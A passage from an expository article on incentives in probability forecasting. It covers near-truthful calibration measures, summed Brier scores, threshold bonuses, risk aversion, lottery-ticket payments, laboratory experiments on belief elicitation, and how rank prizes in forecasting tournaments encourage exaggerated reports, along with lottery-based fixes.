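First, subtract a threshold τ for sampling error and count anything below it as zero. If τ is somewhat larger than the error that chance usually produces, an honest forecaster almost always scores zero, and nobody can score less than that. Second, add the Brier score with a small weight λ:

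new measure = max(calibration error − τ, 0) + λ × Brier score.

Both τ and λ shrink to zero as the record grows, so the result is still complete and sound if the original measure was.

Their bounds are most explicit for the kernel calibration error. This measure multiplies the errors of every pair of forecasts, gives more weight to pairs with similar forecasts, averages the products and takes the square root. With 10,000 forecasts and a threshold of 0.1, the expected amount by which an honest forecaster's error exceeds the threshold is less than one millionth. After the first step, no lie could gain more than that expected amount.

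Under the first step alone, honesty is nearly optimal, but so are many other reports. For example, a forecaster who is always nine points too high also falls below the threshold and scores zero. The Brier term fixes this by penalizing every deviation. If λ is also 0.1, no strategy can lower the expected measure by more than about 0.004% of its value. The proof also implies that a strategy can gain only if the root-mean-square difference between its reports and the truth, taken over the whole record and all possible outcomes, is within about 0.3 percentage points. A forecaster may still tell a large lie after a freak run of luck, but it can't gain by telling such lies regularly.

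For the same protection, the threshold must be about 10/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. The threshold is 0.01 for a million forecasts, but 0.32 for a thousand, which would leave very poor calibration unpenalized. For a hundred forecasts it is 1, so the calibration part is always zero. Someone with a short record must choose between a strong guarantee and a measure that can detect miscalibration.

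On long records, the advantage of lying falls almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows, which is close to the limit set by the impossibility theorem. This greatly improves on the SSCE's constant factor, and it holds even when events depend on each other. The result settles most of the theoretical question, because the remaining incentive to lie is far too small for any forecaster to notice.

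### From theorem to scoreboard

All these guarantees assume that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest weakening this assumption by treating the probabilities as the forecaster's own beliefs. A doctor who believes a tumour has a 40% chance of being malignant then expects the best result from saying 40%, whether or not the belief is correct.

However, these measures do little to reward knowledge. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can keep its SSCE to order 1/√T against any opponent, and an honest expert on uncertain events has an error of the same order. A measure can therefore make experts willing to report honestly without making it worthwhile to become an expert. Foster and Hart's advice to test expertise with the Brier score applies as much to truthful calibration measures as to the ECE.

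The guarantees also assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. Under the near-truthful measure with 10,000 forecasts, overstating every probability by nine points worsens the score by about 0.0008, a tenth of the penalty under the Brier score alone. This penalty outweighs any gain within the measure, but it may be too small to deter a forecaster who wants to please a client or attract attention.

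Truthful measures have been used at least once outside pure theory, to rank the image classifiers of Lu and colleagues described in the previous section. A developer who picks the version of a network with the lowest calibration error can favour uninformative forecasts just as a strategic forecaster would, even though the network itself has no incentive to game the measure.

The simplest protection in a contest is to withhold all outcomes until the last forecast is in. The two-bin measure is then exactly truthful if the events are independent. When forecasters will inevitably see outcomes along the way, as with daily weather, an organizer can pay them by the Brier score and publish a calibration measure without attaching a reward to it. The near-truthful measures are most useful when the reward must depend on calibration itself and the record contains many thousands of forecasts.

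## Proper scores added up over time

An organizer who pays by the Brier score usually pays on a total, such as the score for a season of rain forecasts or a year of political questions. A forecaster who can see the running total has no reason to make bolder forecasts after a bad start or more cautious ones after a good start if the payment falls by the same amount for every unit of loss, the organizer fixes the questions in advance, and the forecasts don't affect the outcomes or the forecaster's later opportunities.

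To see why, suppose the payment is a − b × (total loss), with b positive, and the loss so far is L. Given everything the forecaster has seen, its expected payment is

a − b × L − b × (expected loss on today's question) − b × (expected loss on later questions).

Today's report can't change L, because those losses have already been incurred. It can't change the last term either, because the same questions will follow with the same evidence whatever the forecaster reports today. Only today's expected loss depends on today's report, and under a proper score, reporting the forecaster's true belief minimizes it. The argument holds after any history, so no plan spanning several questions can have a lower expected total loss than honest reporting. It also holds when the events depend on each other, because today's report doesn't change tomorrow's belief, even though today's outcome may. Questions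 can also carry different weights, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports.

Suppose a question stays open for two months and the organizer scores the forecast every day. A forecaster says 30% for the first month, then learns that the event is 70% likely. The best forecast from then on is 70%. Saying 90% to make up for the earlier low forecasts would raise the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.25 on each remaining day and would not reduce the loss from the first month.

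### A bonus for staying under a bar

Many contracts don't pay in proportion to the total score. Suppose a client pays a bonus if the total Brier loss stays at or below a threshold, and nothing otherwise. With one question left, the forecaster believes the event has a 70% chance. The best report depends on how much more loss the forecaster can add without exceeding the threshold.

| Loss still affordable | Best reports | Chance of the bonus | Chance if it reports 70% |
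|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 80% to 100% | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 60% to 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.36 | 40% to 60% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.49 | 30% to 70% | 1 | 1 |

If the forecaster can lose only 0.04 more and still get the bonus, it can't get there with an honest report, because it would lose 0.09 even if the event happened. It has to report at least 80% to have a chance. If it can lose 0.25 more, it can guarantee the bonus by reporting 50%, which loses exactly 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

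Misreporting helps even more with two questions left. Suppose the forecaster believes 70% on both, the events are independent, and it wins the bonus if its total loss is at most 0.40. It starts by saying 62%. If the first event happens, it can lose just over 0.25 more, so saying 50% on the second question guarantees the bonus. If the first event doesn't happen, it can lose only about 0.016 more, so it says 90% and wins only if the second event happens. This strategy wins the bonus with probability 0.91, while honest reports win it with probability 0.49. But the strategy's expected total loss is higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.42 for honest reports.

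The distortion shrinks slowly as the number of remaining questions grows. By a normal approximation, a forecaster that believes 70% and has 50 more such questions to come should report about 78% if it needs one standard deviation of luck to stay under the bar, and about 65% if it is one standard deviation ahead. With 5,000 questions to come, the forecaster that is behind should report about 71%. A prize for beating rivals creates a similar incentive, except that nobody knows the bar in advance.

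### Forecasters who dislike risk

Even a payment that is linear in dollars may not be linear in what the forecaster cares about. Suppose a question pays $100 × (1 − Brier loss), and the forecaster's satisfaction with money is a curve u that flattens as earnings rise. If it believes p and reports r, setting the slope of its expected satisfaction to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(earnings if the event happens)/u′(earnings if it doesn't).

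Here u′ is the value of one more dollar. For a risk-neutral forecaster, the last ratio is 1 and the forecaster reports its true belief. An extra dollar is worth more to a risk-averse forecaster after the outcome it thinks unlikely, because that outcome leaves it poorer, so the ratio moves its report toward 50%.

A forecaster's running total does not affect its reports if it has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning its utility is u(w) = −exp(−w/c). Since exp(−(past + new)/c) equals exp(−past/c) × exp(−new/c), past earnings multiply the utility of every option by the same factor. The forecaster still shades its reports, but by the same amount whether it is rich or poor. With most other utility curves, the total does matter. A forecaster whose utility grows with the square root of its earnings, and who believes 80% on the final question, reports 74% if it has earned nothing so far and just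 under 80% if it has already earned $1,000.

A forecaster's report changes when questions are related, even if its past earnings don't affect the report. The forecaster in the table has constant absolute risk aversion with c = $100, which means it would accept a certain $38 instead of a 50% chance of $100. Its true belief is 80% on every question.

| Questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| One question, or several independent ones | 72% |
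| Two questions about the same event | 67% |
| Two events that can't both fail to happen | 74% |
| One question, with the payment cut from $100 to $10 | 79% |

Asking about the same event twice doubles the score at stake, so the forecaster hedges more. If the questions are about two different events and at most one can fail to happen, the forecaster never takes both large losses together, so it can report more honestly.

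A stake outside the contest has a larger effect. Suppose the same forecaster is a farmer who believes rain has a 50% chance and will lose $100 if it stays dry. Reporting a lower chance of rain works as insurance, because it earns the farmer more if it stays dry. The best report is about 34%.

In *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture notes on experimental economics, Healy (2026) lists two remedies that Savage proposed in 1971: keeping the payments small, or paying in chances of winning a prize instead of money. Later economists added a third, measuring each person's attitude to risk and correcting the reports afterwards. Small payments bring the report in the table back to 79%, but they also give people little reason to think hard about the question.

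### Choosing questions and choosing when to stop

Forecasting sites often let people choose which questions to answer and show them their average score. An honest forecaster with belief p expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p) on the next question. If the forecaster's average so far is 0.12, answering lowers it in expectation only when p(1 − p) is below 0.12, so p must be below about 14% or above about 86%. Skipping questions with beliefs between those values gives the forecaster a better expected average, even if it knows far more about them than anyone else.

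The range of questions worth answering shrinks as the score improves. At an average of 0.085, only questions with probabilities below 9.4% or above 90.6% are worth answering. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by a Metaculus employee, uses those figures to show how little can be learned from a score of 0.085 alone, since a perfect forecaster would get the same score on questions with those two probabilities.

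Letting forecasters choose when to stop also distorts the probabilities they report. Suppose a forecaster can answer one or two questions, each about a fair coin flip, and wants the lowest expected average loss. If it always says 50%, its average loss is 0.25. But it can say 67% for heads on the first flip. If heads comes up, its loss is 0.11 and it stops. If tails comes up, its loss is 0.44, so it answers the second question with 50% and brings the average down to 0.35. Its expected average loss is then 0.23. The forecaster gains from making its first score more variable because it can stop after a good score and average a bad one with a second score.

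Forecasters risk less when they gamble on near-certain questions. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* points out that if someone gives 100% to events with a 99% chance, the error takes many forecasts to show. On 20 independent events of this kind, that forecaster has an 82% chance of a perfect score, and the expected loss per question is 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for forecasting 99%. A forecaster who can quit or open a new account after a bad result therefore gives up very little for a good chance at a perfect score.

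An organizer can remove both incentives by fixing the list of questions and entering a default forecast d wherever the forecaster gives none. Skipping a question then has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (p − d)², so answering honestly lowers the expected loss by (p − d)², regardless of the running score. The forecaster has no reason to avoid hard questions or stop early, because the questions it leaves unanswered are still scored.

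*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* adjusts for difficulty differently, by comparing the actual Brier score with the score the forecaster would expect if its own forecasts were correct, which is r(1 − r) for a report of r. As the post acknowledges, this comparison isn't proper, because someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, expects 0.25 and looks perfectly accurate. Rewarding forecasters for beating their own expected score would be even worse. If a forecaster believes p and reports r, the expected difference between the two scores is (r − p)(2r − 1). This is lowest when r is halfway between p and 50%, so a forecaster who believes 80% would do best to report 65%.

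### Forecasts that change the event

A proper score rewards accuracy, and a forecaster who can influence an event may be able to make it easier to forecast. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of passing an exam and earns money for forecasting the result. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.24. If she says 0% and fails on purpose, her loss is zero.

Announcing a forecast can be enough to change the outcome. Suppose that if an analyst announces a 40% chance of a bank run, the true chance stays at 40%, but if the analyst announces 95%, frightened customers raise the true chance to 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected losses are 0.24 and 0.05, so the analyst gets a better expected score by causing the panic. Any scoring formula that rewards confident, correct forecasts has this problem, so the organizer has to prevent the forecaster from influencing the outcome or choose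 events that the forecaster can't affect.

### Paying in lottery tickets

Savage's second remedy has become the standard one in laboratories. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) credits the idea to Smith in 1961 and its popularity to Hossain and Okui, whose 2009 paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave it its name. In their version, the experimenter computes the forecaster's loss, draws a random number, and pays a fixed prize if the loss is smaller than the number. With the Brier loss and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is one minus the loss.

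Suppose the prize is $8 and the loser gets nothing. If P is the overall chance of winning and u(x) is the satisfaction from receiving $x, expected satisfaction is u(0) + P × (u(8) − u(0)). This is linear in P whatever the shape of u, so anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize should minimize the expected Brier loss.

With many questions, the organizer should hold a single lottery at the end, with a chance of winning equal to one minus the average loss. If the organizer holds a separate lottery after every question, the forecaster can win more than one prize, so risk aversion over the total number of prizes becomes a problem again. Picking one question at random and holding a lottery only for that question works equally well.

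Lottery tickets don't help with bars, self-chosen questions or events that the forecaster can influence. They don't remove outside stakes either. The farmer who loses $100 in a dry season still values the prize more when it stays dry, and now reports 27%.

The remedy also assumes that people weight the stated odds by how likely they think each outcome is, then add the results. The table shows the odds for several reports about whether an urn is red, and the overall chance for someone who is 80% sure it is red.

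| Report | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance at a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Lowering the report from 80% to 70% adds 15 percentage points to the chance of winning if the urn is blue and subtracts only 5 if it is red. Someone who doesn't weight those two numbers by the probability of each urn may think the lower report is better. This mistake reduces the overall chance of winning an $8 prize by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents.

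### What people do when they see the odds

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played ten rounds, with about 60 students in each version of the experiment. In each round, the experimenters told them the chance that a red urn had been selected over a blue one, such as eight in ten, and then asked them for that chance, so they only had to repeat the number. (The students then saw balls drawn from the urn and updated their guesses, but those answers are harder to judge.) The experimenters told every student that an accurate report gave them the best chance of the $8 prize, but what else the students learned about the payment varied by version.

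| What students saw | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on screen for each possible report, and odds earned after each round | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the payment rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details of the payment rule | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Odds earned after each round only: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
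| Odds earned after each round only: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

Explaining the incentives in full nearly doubled the rate of false reports. When the chance wasn't 50%, students who saw the odds shifted 28% of their reports toward 50%, compared with 6% among students who saw no details. Attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict who misreported. The calculator helped, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two lotteries. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the false reports at chances other than 50% to the task itself, 25% to that difficulty and 37% to some other feature of the incentives. One student explained in the exit survey that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

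The last two rows come closest to a visible running score. These students began with no details and learned what each report had earned only as the rounds went by, and their false reports rose by more than half. When the chances were uneven, the share of reports shifted toward 50% rose from 3% to 9%, and the share shifted toward the nearer extreme rose from 15% to 28%. Danz and colleagues treat the rise in false reports as further evidence of a pull toward the centre, but feedback seems to have led people to experiment in both directions.

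Two further tests suggest that the incentives are the cause. Danz and colleagues showed 162 people the lottery pairs without asking about their beliefs, and most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. When red had a 20% chance of counting, 51% chose a pair that was too close to even. In online sessions that paid money according to the ordinary Brier rule, false reports were also more common with details (39%) than without (26%) when the chance wasn't 50%.

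Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which participants estimate their chance of winning a tournament. When participants weren't given payment details, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who performed equally well. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

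Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the centre. Experiments with new participants have produced different results. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, had people answer both alone and in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a number by chat, so that the transcripts would reveal any plan to misreport. Under the binarized rule, 97% of individuals gave the right chance of drawing a red marble from a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20, and 85% gave 50% for a fair coin. When participants weren't shown the payment details, the figures were 92% and 94%, so hiding the incentives didn't consistently improve accuracy.

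The chats contained little scheming, though the count varies between versions of the analysis. Healy and Kagel's slides list eight of 61 pairs as departing from a stated belief under the binarized rule, while Healy's 2026 notes list one or two. In another test, Healy and Kagel paid 60 people by a linear rule, under which the best report is always 0% or 100%. Nine in ten individuals still gave the honest answer for the jar, and so did every pair.

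Healy and Kagel don't say the Pittsburgh result was wrong. Their participants typed a number, whereas the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider while the odds changed beneath it. The instructions, payments and pictures also differed. The slider may have produced inexact answers and drawn attention to the odds. Healy and Kagel advise explaining the rule in the instructions, keeping the odds off the decision screen, and telling people that truthful answers maximize their expected earnings. This advice also fits the Pittsburgh experiment, where a verbal description did almost as well as no details.

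Healy and Kagel also recommend replacing the binarized rule with a list of choices. In each row, the person chooses between winning the prize if the event happens and winning it with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely should choose the event up to row 70 and the stated chance after that. The experimenter picks one row at random and carries out the person's choice, so switching at a false point can give the person a worse option in some rows but never a better one. People only have to compare two options at a time and don't have to combine two lotteries in their heads. However, the incentive to report truthfully is weaker. For someone who believes 80%, a ten-point misreport lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point, half as much as under the binarized rule.

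These experiments are better evidence about confusion and habit than about the limits of strategic behaviour. Participants had about an hour, could win a few dollars, and were apparently somewhat reluctant to lie. A forecaster that optimizes its score over thousands of questions would quickly find the best report under the linear rule and would have no trouble multiplying the odds under the binarized rule.

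### Hedging between a forecast and another task

Experimenters often pay people both for playing a game and for predicting what their partner will do, so the people predicting have an outside stake in the outcome. Suppose a player earns $10 by cooperating if her partner also cooperates, and another $10 for correctly guessing the partner's choice. She cooperates, and thinks the partner will too with probability 70%. Guessing "cooperate" gives her $20 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong, while guessing "defect" guarantees $10. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her earnings, she slightly prefers the guarantee (3.16 against 3.13), so she guesses "defect" even though she thinks cooperation is more likely.

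Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested for hedging in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, using a design that in theory removes the opportunity to hedge. They found no major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. When it was transparent and the incentive was strong, many participants hedged, and some changed their own play because they expected others to hedge. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) varied the size of the payments, the forecaster's stake in the event and the chance to hedge with a second action, and found complex distortions in the reported beliefs. Healy summarizes their evidence on hedging across tasks as "very little".

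The usual precaution is to pay for only one task, chosen at random. In *S Equilibrium* (2023), a game theory experiment with 141 participants, each round paid for either the game or the stated belief. Under this rule, guessing "cooperate" in the example above gives the player a 70% chance of $10 and guessing "defect" gives her a 50% chance, so she has no reason to hedge.

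## Prizes for rank in forecasting tournaments

Most forecasting contests reward rank, so a contestant's result depends on how well rivals do. The Good Judgment Project gave "superforecaster" status to its top 2%, and Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, awards prizes to the highest-ranked models. Honest reports still give the best expected Brier score, but a false report can raise the chance of finishing with the lowest total, which is all that matters to someone who only wants to win.

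*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question and two forecasters. One thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. Its expected Brier loss rises from 0.160 to 0.183, but the prize depends only on rank.

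The rival can answer with 96%, and the reports keep rising. If the two forecasters know each other's beliefs and ties are settled by a coin toss, they both end up reporting 100%. Neither gains by reporting less, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen. The organizer can then no longer tell which forecaster believes 80% and which believes 90%.

Replacing the Brier score with another formula doesn't solve this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. With T yes-or-no questions, there are 2^T possible sets of outcomes. If the rivals' reports are fixed, each list of forecasts wins on some of these sets and loses on the rest. The number of such patterns is finite, but the number of possible lists is infinite, so some false lists must do exactly as well as honest ones.

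### A score plus a bonus for winning

Forecasters often care about both accuracy and rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model this as a game in which two forecasters predict one event. Each is paid according to a proper score and gets a bonus, in money or just satisfaction, for beating the other. They find that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%, and they study both the best response to an honest rival and the equilibrium when both compete.

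A simplified version shows why. Suppose a forecaster earns $10 × (1 − Brier loss), plus a bonus of $B for beating a rival. It has no idea what the rival will say, so it treats every report from 0% to 100% as equally likely, whatever the outcome. The higher report wins if the event happens and the lower one wins if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes p and reports r therefore wins with probability

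p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r).

This is one minus the expected absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The absolute difference is the improper loss from the first section, and the report that minimizes its expected value is always 0% or 100%. The bonus therefore gives the forecaster a reason to report a probability more extreme than p, even though doing so lowers the expected Brier payment. For a belief of 60%, the best report is 70% with a bonus of $10, 80% with $20, and 100% with $40 or more.

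With a $20 bonus, only 60% of the events this forecaster calls 80% likely will happen. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that competition can thus make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A client who understands the incentives can correct for them, here by reading 80% as 60%. But the forecaster reports every belief above 67% as 100%, so the client can't tell those beliefs apart.

Exaggeration can even help a client who simply averages everyone's forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and co-authors, which found that, under a common model of how forecasters get their information, the average of "gamed" forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Simple averages tend to be too cautious, and some exaggeration offsets that. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts already correct for the caution and can take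 advantage of honest reports.

### Why the best forecasters may not win

Even when everyone reports honestly, the winner of a large contest may be far from the best forecaster. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated contests of 100 questions, with ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. A contestant with an error of σ reported the true probability plus or minus σ, choosing the direction at random for each question.

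The more accurate of two contestants usually wins head to head. A contestant with an error of 10 points beats one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But in Aldous's tournament of 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

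A tournament on 100 fair coin flips shows why. A contestant who knows the coins are fair says 50% every time and gets a total Brier loss of exactly 25. One who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected loss of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. One who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected loss of 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. Among hundreds of such contestants, a few will do about three standard deviations better than expected and finish near 23. The perfect forecasters all make the same forecasts and get the same score, so adding more of them doesn't improve the group's best score.

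The effect depends on the field containing nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous made the smallest error 5, 10 or 15 points instead of zero, the chance of winning soon began to fall with rank, although the best forecasters still won less often than one would expect. He also points out that his contestants err independently. Real contestants read the same news and tend to err in the same direction, so they submit fewer different sets of forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of later questions, so its tournaments evidently selected for some skill.

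If lucky errors win prizes, a skilled contestant may want to add errors on purpose. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contestant who knows the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions and faces 30 less accurate rivals. Honest forecasts put this contestant in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The gain from distorting one forecast was much smaller once the contest had about ten questions.

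In a simulated tournament with ten yes-or-no questions, the contestants who reached the top five most often were skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and moved it to 0% or 100% at random. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five less often than even unskilled ones. Prizes for the top few places in short contests can therefore reward gambling and lack of skill.

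### Playing from ahead and from behind

Interim standings tell contestants how much luck they need. Suppose two rivals report r and s on a question. The first gains on the second by

(s − y)² − (r − y)² = s² − r² + 2y(r − s),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The gains in the two cases differ by 2(r − s), so the gap between the rivals can move only as far as their reports differ. A leader who copies the rival freezes the gap. A trailing forecaster needs to disagree with the leader, and a more extreme report is useful only if it increases the disagreement.

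In a two-player contest, for example, the leader might enter the last question with a total loss 0.20 lower than the other player's. Both believe the event has a 70% chance.

| Leader says | Trailing player says | Trailing player's gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't | Trailing player's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.09 | −0.51 | 0 |
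| 70% | 50% | −0.16 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To beat an honest leader, the trailing player has to bet against its own belief by reporting a probability below about 54%, and hope the event doesn't happen. It can't win by agreeing with the leader or by exaggerating in the same direction. If the leader sees the trailing player's report before making its own, it can copy that report and win for certain.

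If the two players report at the same time, each has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader says 56% with probability 0.7 and 44% with probability 0.3, while the trailing player says 0% with probability 0.7 and 100% with probability 0.3. Neither ever reports 70%, and the trailing player wins 21% of the time. With a lead of more than 0.25, the leader can guarantee a win by saying 50%.

With many questions left, the distortion is milder. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final gap that comes from the other questions, and let z be how many standard deviations a forecaster expects to finish behind. A normal approximation gives the best report as roughly the r that solves

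r − p = (2z/σ) × p(1 − p) × (r − s).

The best report moves away from the rival's report s when the forecaster is behind, and toward s when the forecaster is ahead and z is negative. Suppose 100 similar questions remain, the forecaster believes 70% on each, and the rival reports 50%, so σ is about 1.8. The best report is then 76% if the forecaster is one standard deviation behind and 66% if one standard deviation ahead. With 10,000 questions left, both reports are within half a percentage point of 70%.

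### Do people change their risks when they fall behind?

Some contestants clearly play for rank. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest on college basketball games. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and a contest on the events of 2022 as examples of winners who reported more extreme probabilities than they believed. But Landgraf chose his forecasts before the games, so his case doesn't show how people respond to interim standings.

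Mutual funds are a closer parallel, because new money tends to flow to the year's best performers and managers can follow their rank throughout the year. In 1996 Brown, Harlow and Starks reported that among 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991, those behind at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns more in the second half than those ahead. In 1997 Chevalier and Ellison compared funds' holdings in September and December, and found that funds changed their risk in ways consistent with the incentives created by the flow of new money.

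Busse challenged the first result in 2001, finding the pattern in monthly returns but not in daily returns, which give a much better estimate of volatility within a single year. This criticism concerns volatility estimated from returns, so it applies less directly to Chevalier and Ellison's evidence from holdings. Funds still plausibly respond to their rank, but the size of the effect is in doubt, and managers have other reasons to change their risks late in the year.

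### How honest is a long contest?

Monroe and colleagues show that when the lowest total score wins, honesty can fail to be the best policy even in a long contest if one forecaster is much better than the others. Many people assume that a long enough contest prevents this, a belief the paper calls "folklore".

In their example, one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, while the others know nothing and say 50%. Suppose the informed forecaster can always identify an outcome that is 90% likely. The others lose 0.25 on every question, so the informed forecaster wins if its average loss is lower. The table shows how its chance of winning depends on the probability it reports for the likely outcome.

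| Report | Wins if the unlikely outcome occurs in fewer than | Chance of losing over 12 questions | Expected loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 30% of cases | 2.6% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 40% of cases | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| 51% | 49.5% of cases | 0.05% | 0.24 |

By moving toward its rivals' forecasts, the leader gives up accuracy it doesn't need and protects itself against a bad run. Monroe and colleagues prove a version in which every contestant's reports may differ slightly from their beliefs. If the information gap is large and there are enough questions, reporting the midpoint between the informed belief and 50%, here 70%, wins for every set of outcomes where a nearly honest report would win, and for some others. So no equilibrium can be close to honest, however long the contest.

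The formula for z and σ suggests why adding questions doesn't help. If one forecaster is better by a fixed amount per question, its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, while σ grows only as the square root of that number. The ratio z/σ, which sets the size of the distortion, therefore stays the same.

The benefit of misreporting shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 100 questions in the example, an honest leader's chance of losing is below one in ten million, so a leader with even a slight preference for accuracy would report honestly. But an organizer can't count on honesty, because a leader who cares only about winning loses almost nothing by reporting 70%.

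Monroe and colleagues also prove a positive result for two forecasters who are closely matched. Its central step is simple. Suppose that, whatever happens on the other questions, a forecaster's chance of winning is close to a straight line in its score on today's question. Let β be the slope of the line and ε the largest distance between the line and the true chance. Reporting r instead of a belief p costs β(r − p)² along the line, and the departures from the line can give back at most 2ε. The best report is therefore within

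√(2ε/β)

of the belief. The proof is in Monroe and colleagues' extended version (2024).

The chance of winning is nearly linear in the score gap only if the forecaster is quite unsure who will win. The theorem requires that the difference in scores on each question vary smoothly and by more than a negligible amount, and that the final gap have a standard deviation of at least 4 whatever the forecaster reports. Each forecaster must also think its chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. Under these conditions, every report is within a constant times 1/√σ of the forecaster's belief, where σ is now the standard deviation of the final gap. Since σ grows like the square root of the number of questions T, this bound shrinks like T^(−1/4).

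These conditions are hard to meet. If two forecasters' probabilities differ by 20 percentage points on events that are really coin flips, the gap in their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over T such questions the standard deviation is 0.2 × √T, which reaches 4 only after 400 questions. The two must also stay evenly matched throughout, and a small difference in skill decides a very long contest.

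The bound is also loose. The straight-line argument allows misreports of up to about 14 percentage points for an even contest with σ = 4, but under the approximate formula above, a forecaster who is half a standard deviation behind, believes 70% and faces a rival at 50% should report only about 71%.

When a contest has more than two strong contestants, each has to beat the best score of the others, and that score will probably be partly due to luck. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect good forecasters in large contests to exaggerate their forecasts. They suggest that organizers show less on the leaderboard, because contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

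### Awarding the prize by lottery

An organizer can restore honest reporting by using scores to set each contestant's chance of winning. The simplest method, making each chance equal to the contestant's share of the total score, still distorts reports because the total depends on the outcome. A point is worth more after some outcomes than others, so contestants shift their reports toward the less likely outcome.

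Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, avoid this by subtraction. They pay each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so its best report is still its true belief. Witkowski and colleagues use the same idea in their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n forecasters and a score R equal to one minus the Brier loss, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

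1/n + (1/n) × (R of forecaster i − average R of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to one. For example, three forecasters report 80%, 60% and 30%.

| Forecaster | Score if the event happens | Chance of the prize | Score if it doesn't | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% | 0.96 | 42.8% | 0.36 | 19.5% |
| Says 60% | 0.84 | 36.8% | 0.64 | 33.5% |
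| Says 30% | 0.51 | 20.3% | 0.91 | 47.0% |

If the first forecaster believes 80%, it expects a 38.2% chance of the prize, and reporting 100% would reduce that to 36.8%. With several questions, the organizer averages each forecaster's chances over all of them and holds one lottery. Honest reporting is then strictly best whatever the rivals do, even if the events are related. Attitudes to risk don't matter either, for the same reason as with the lottery tickets in the previous section.

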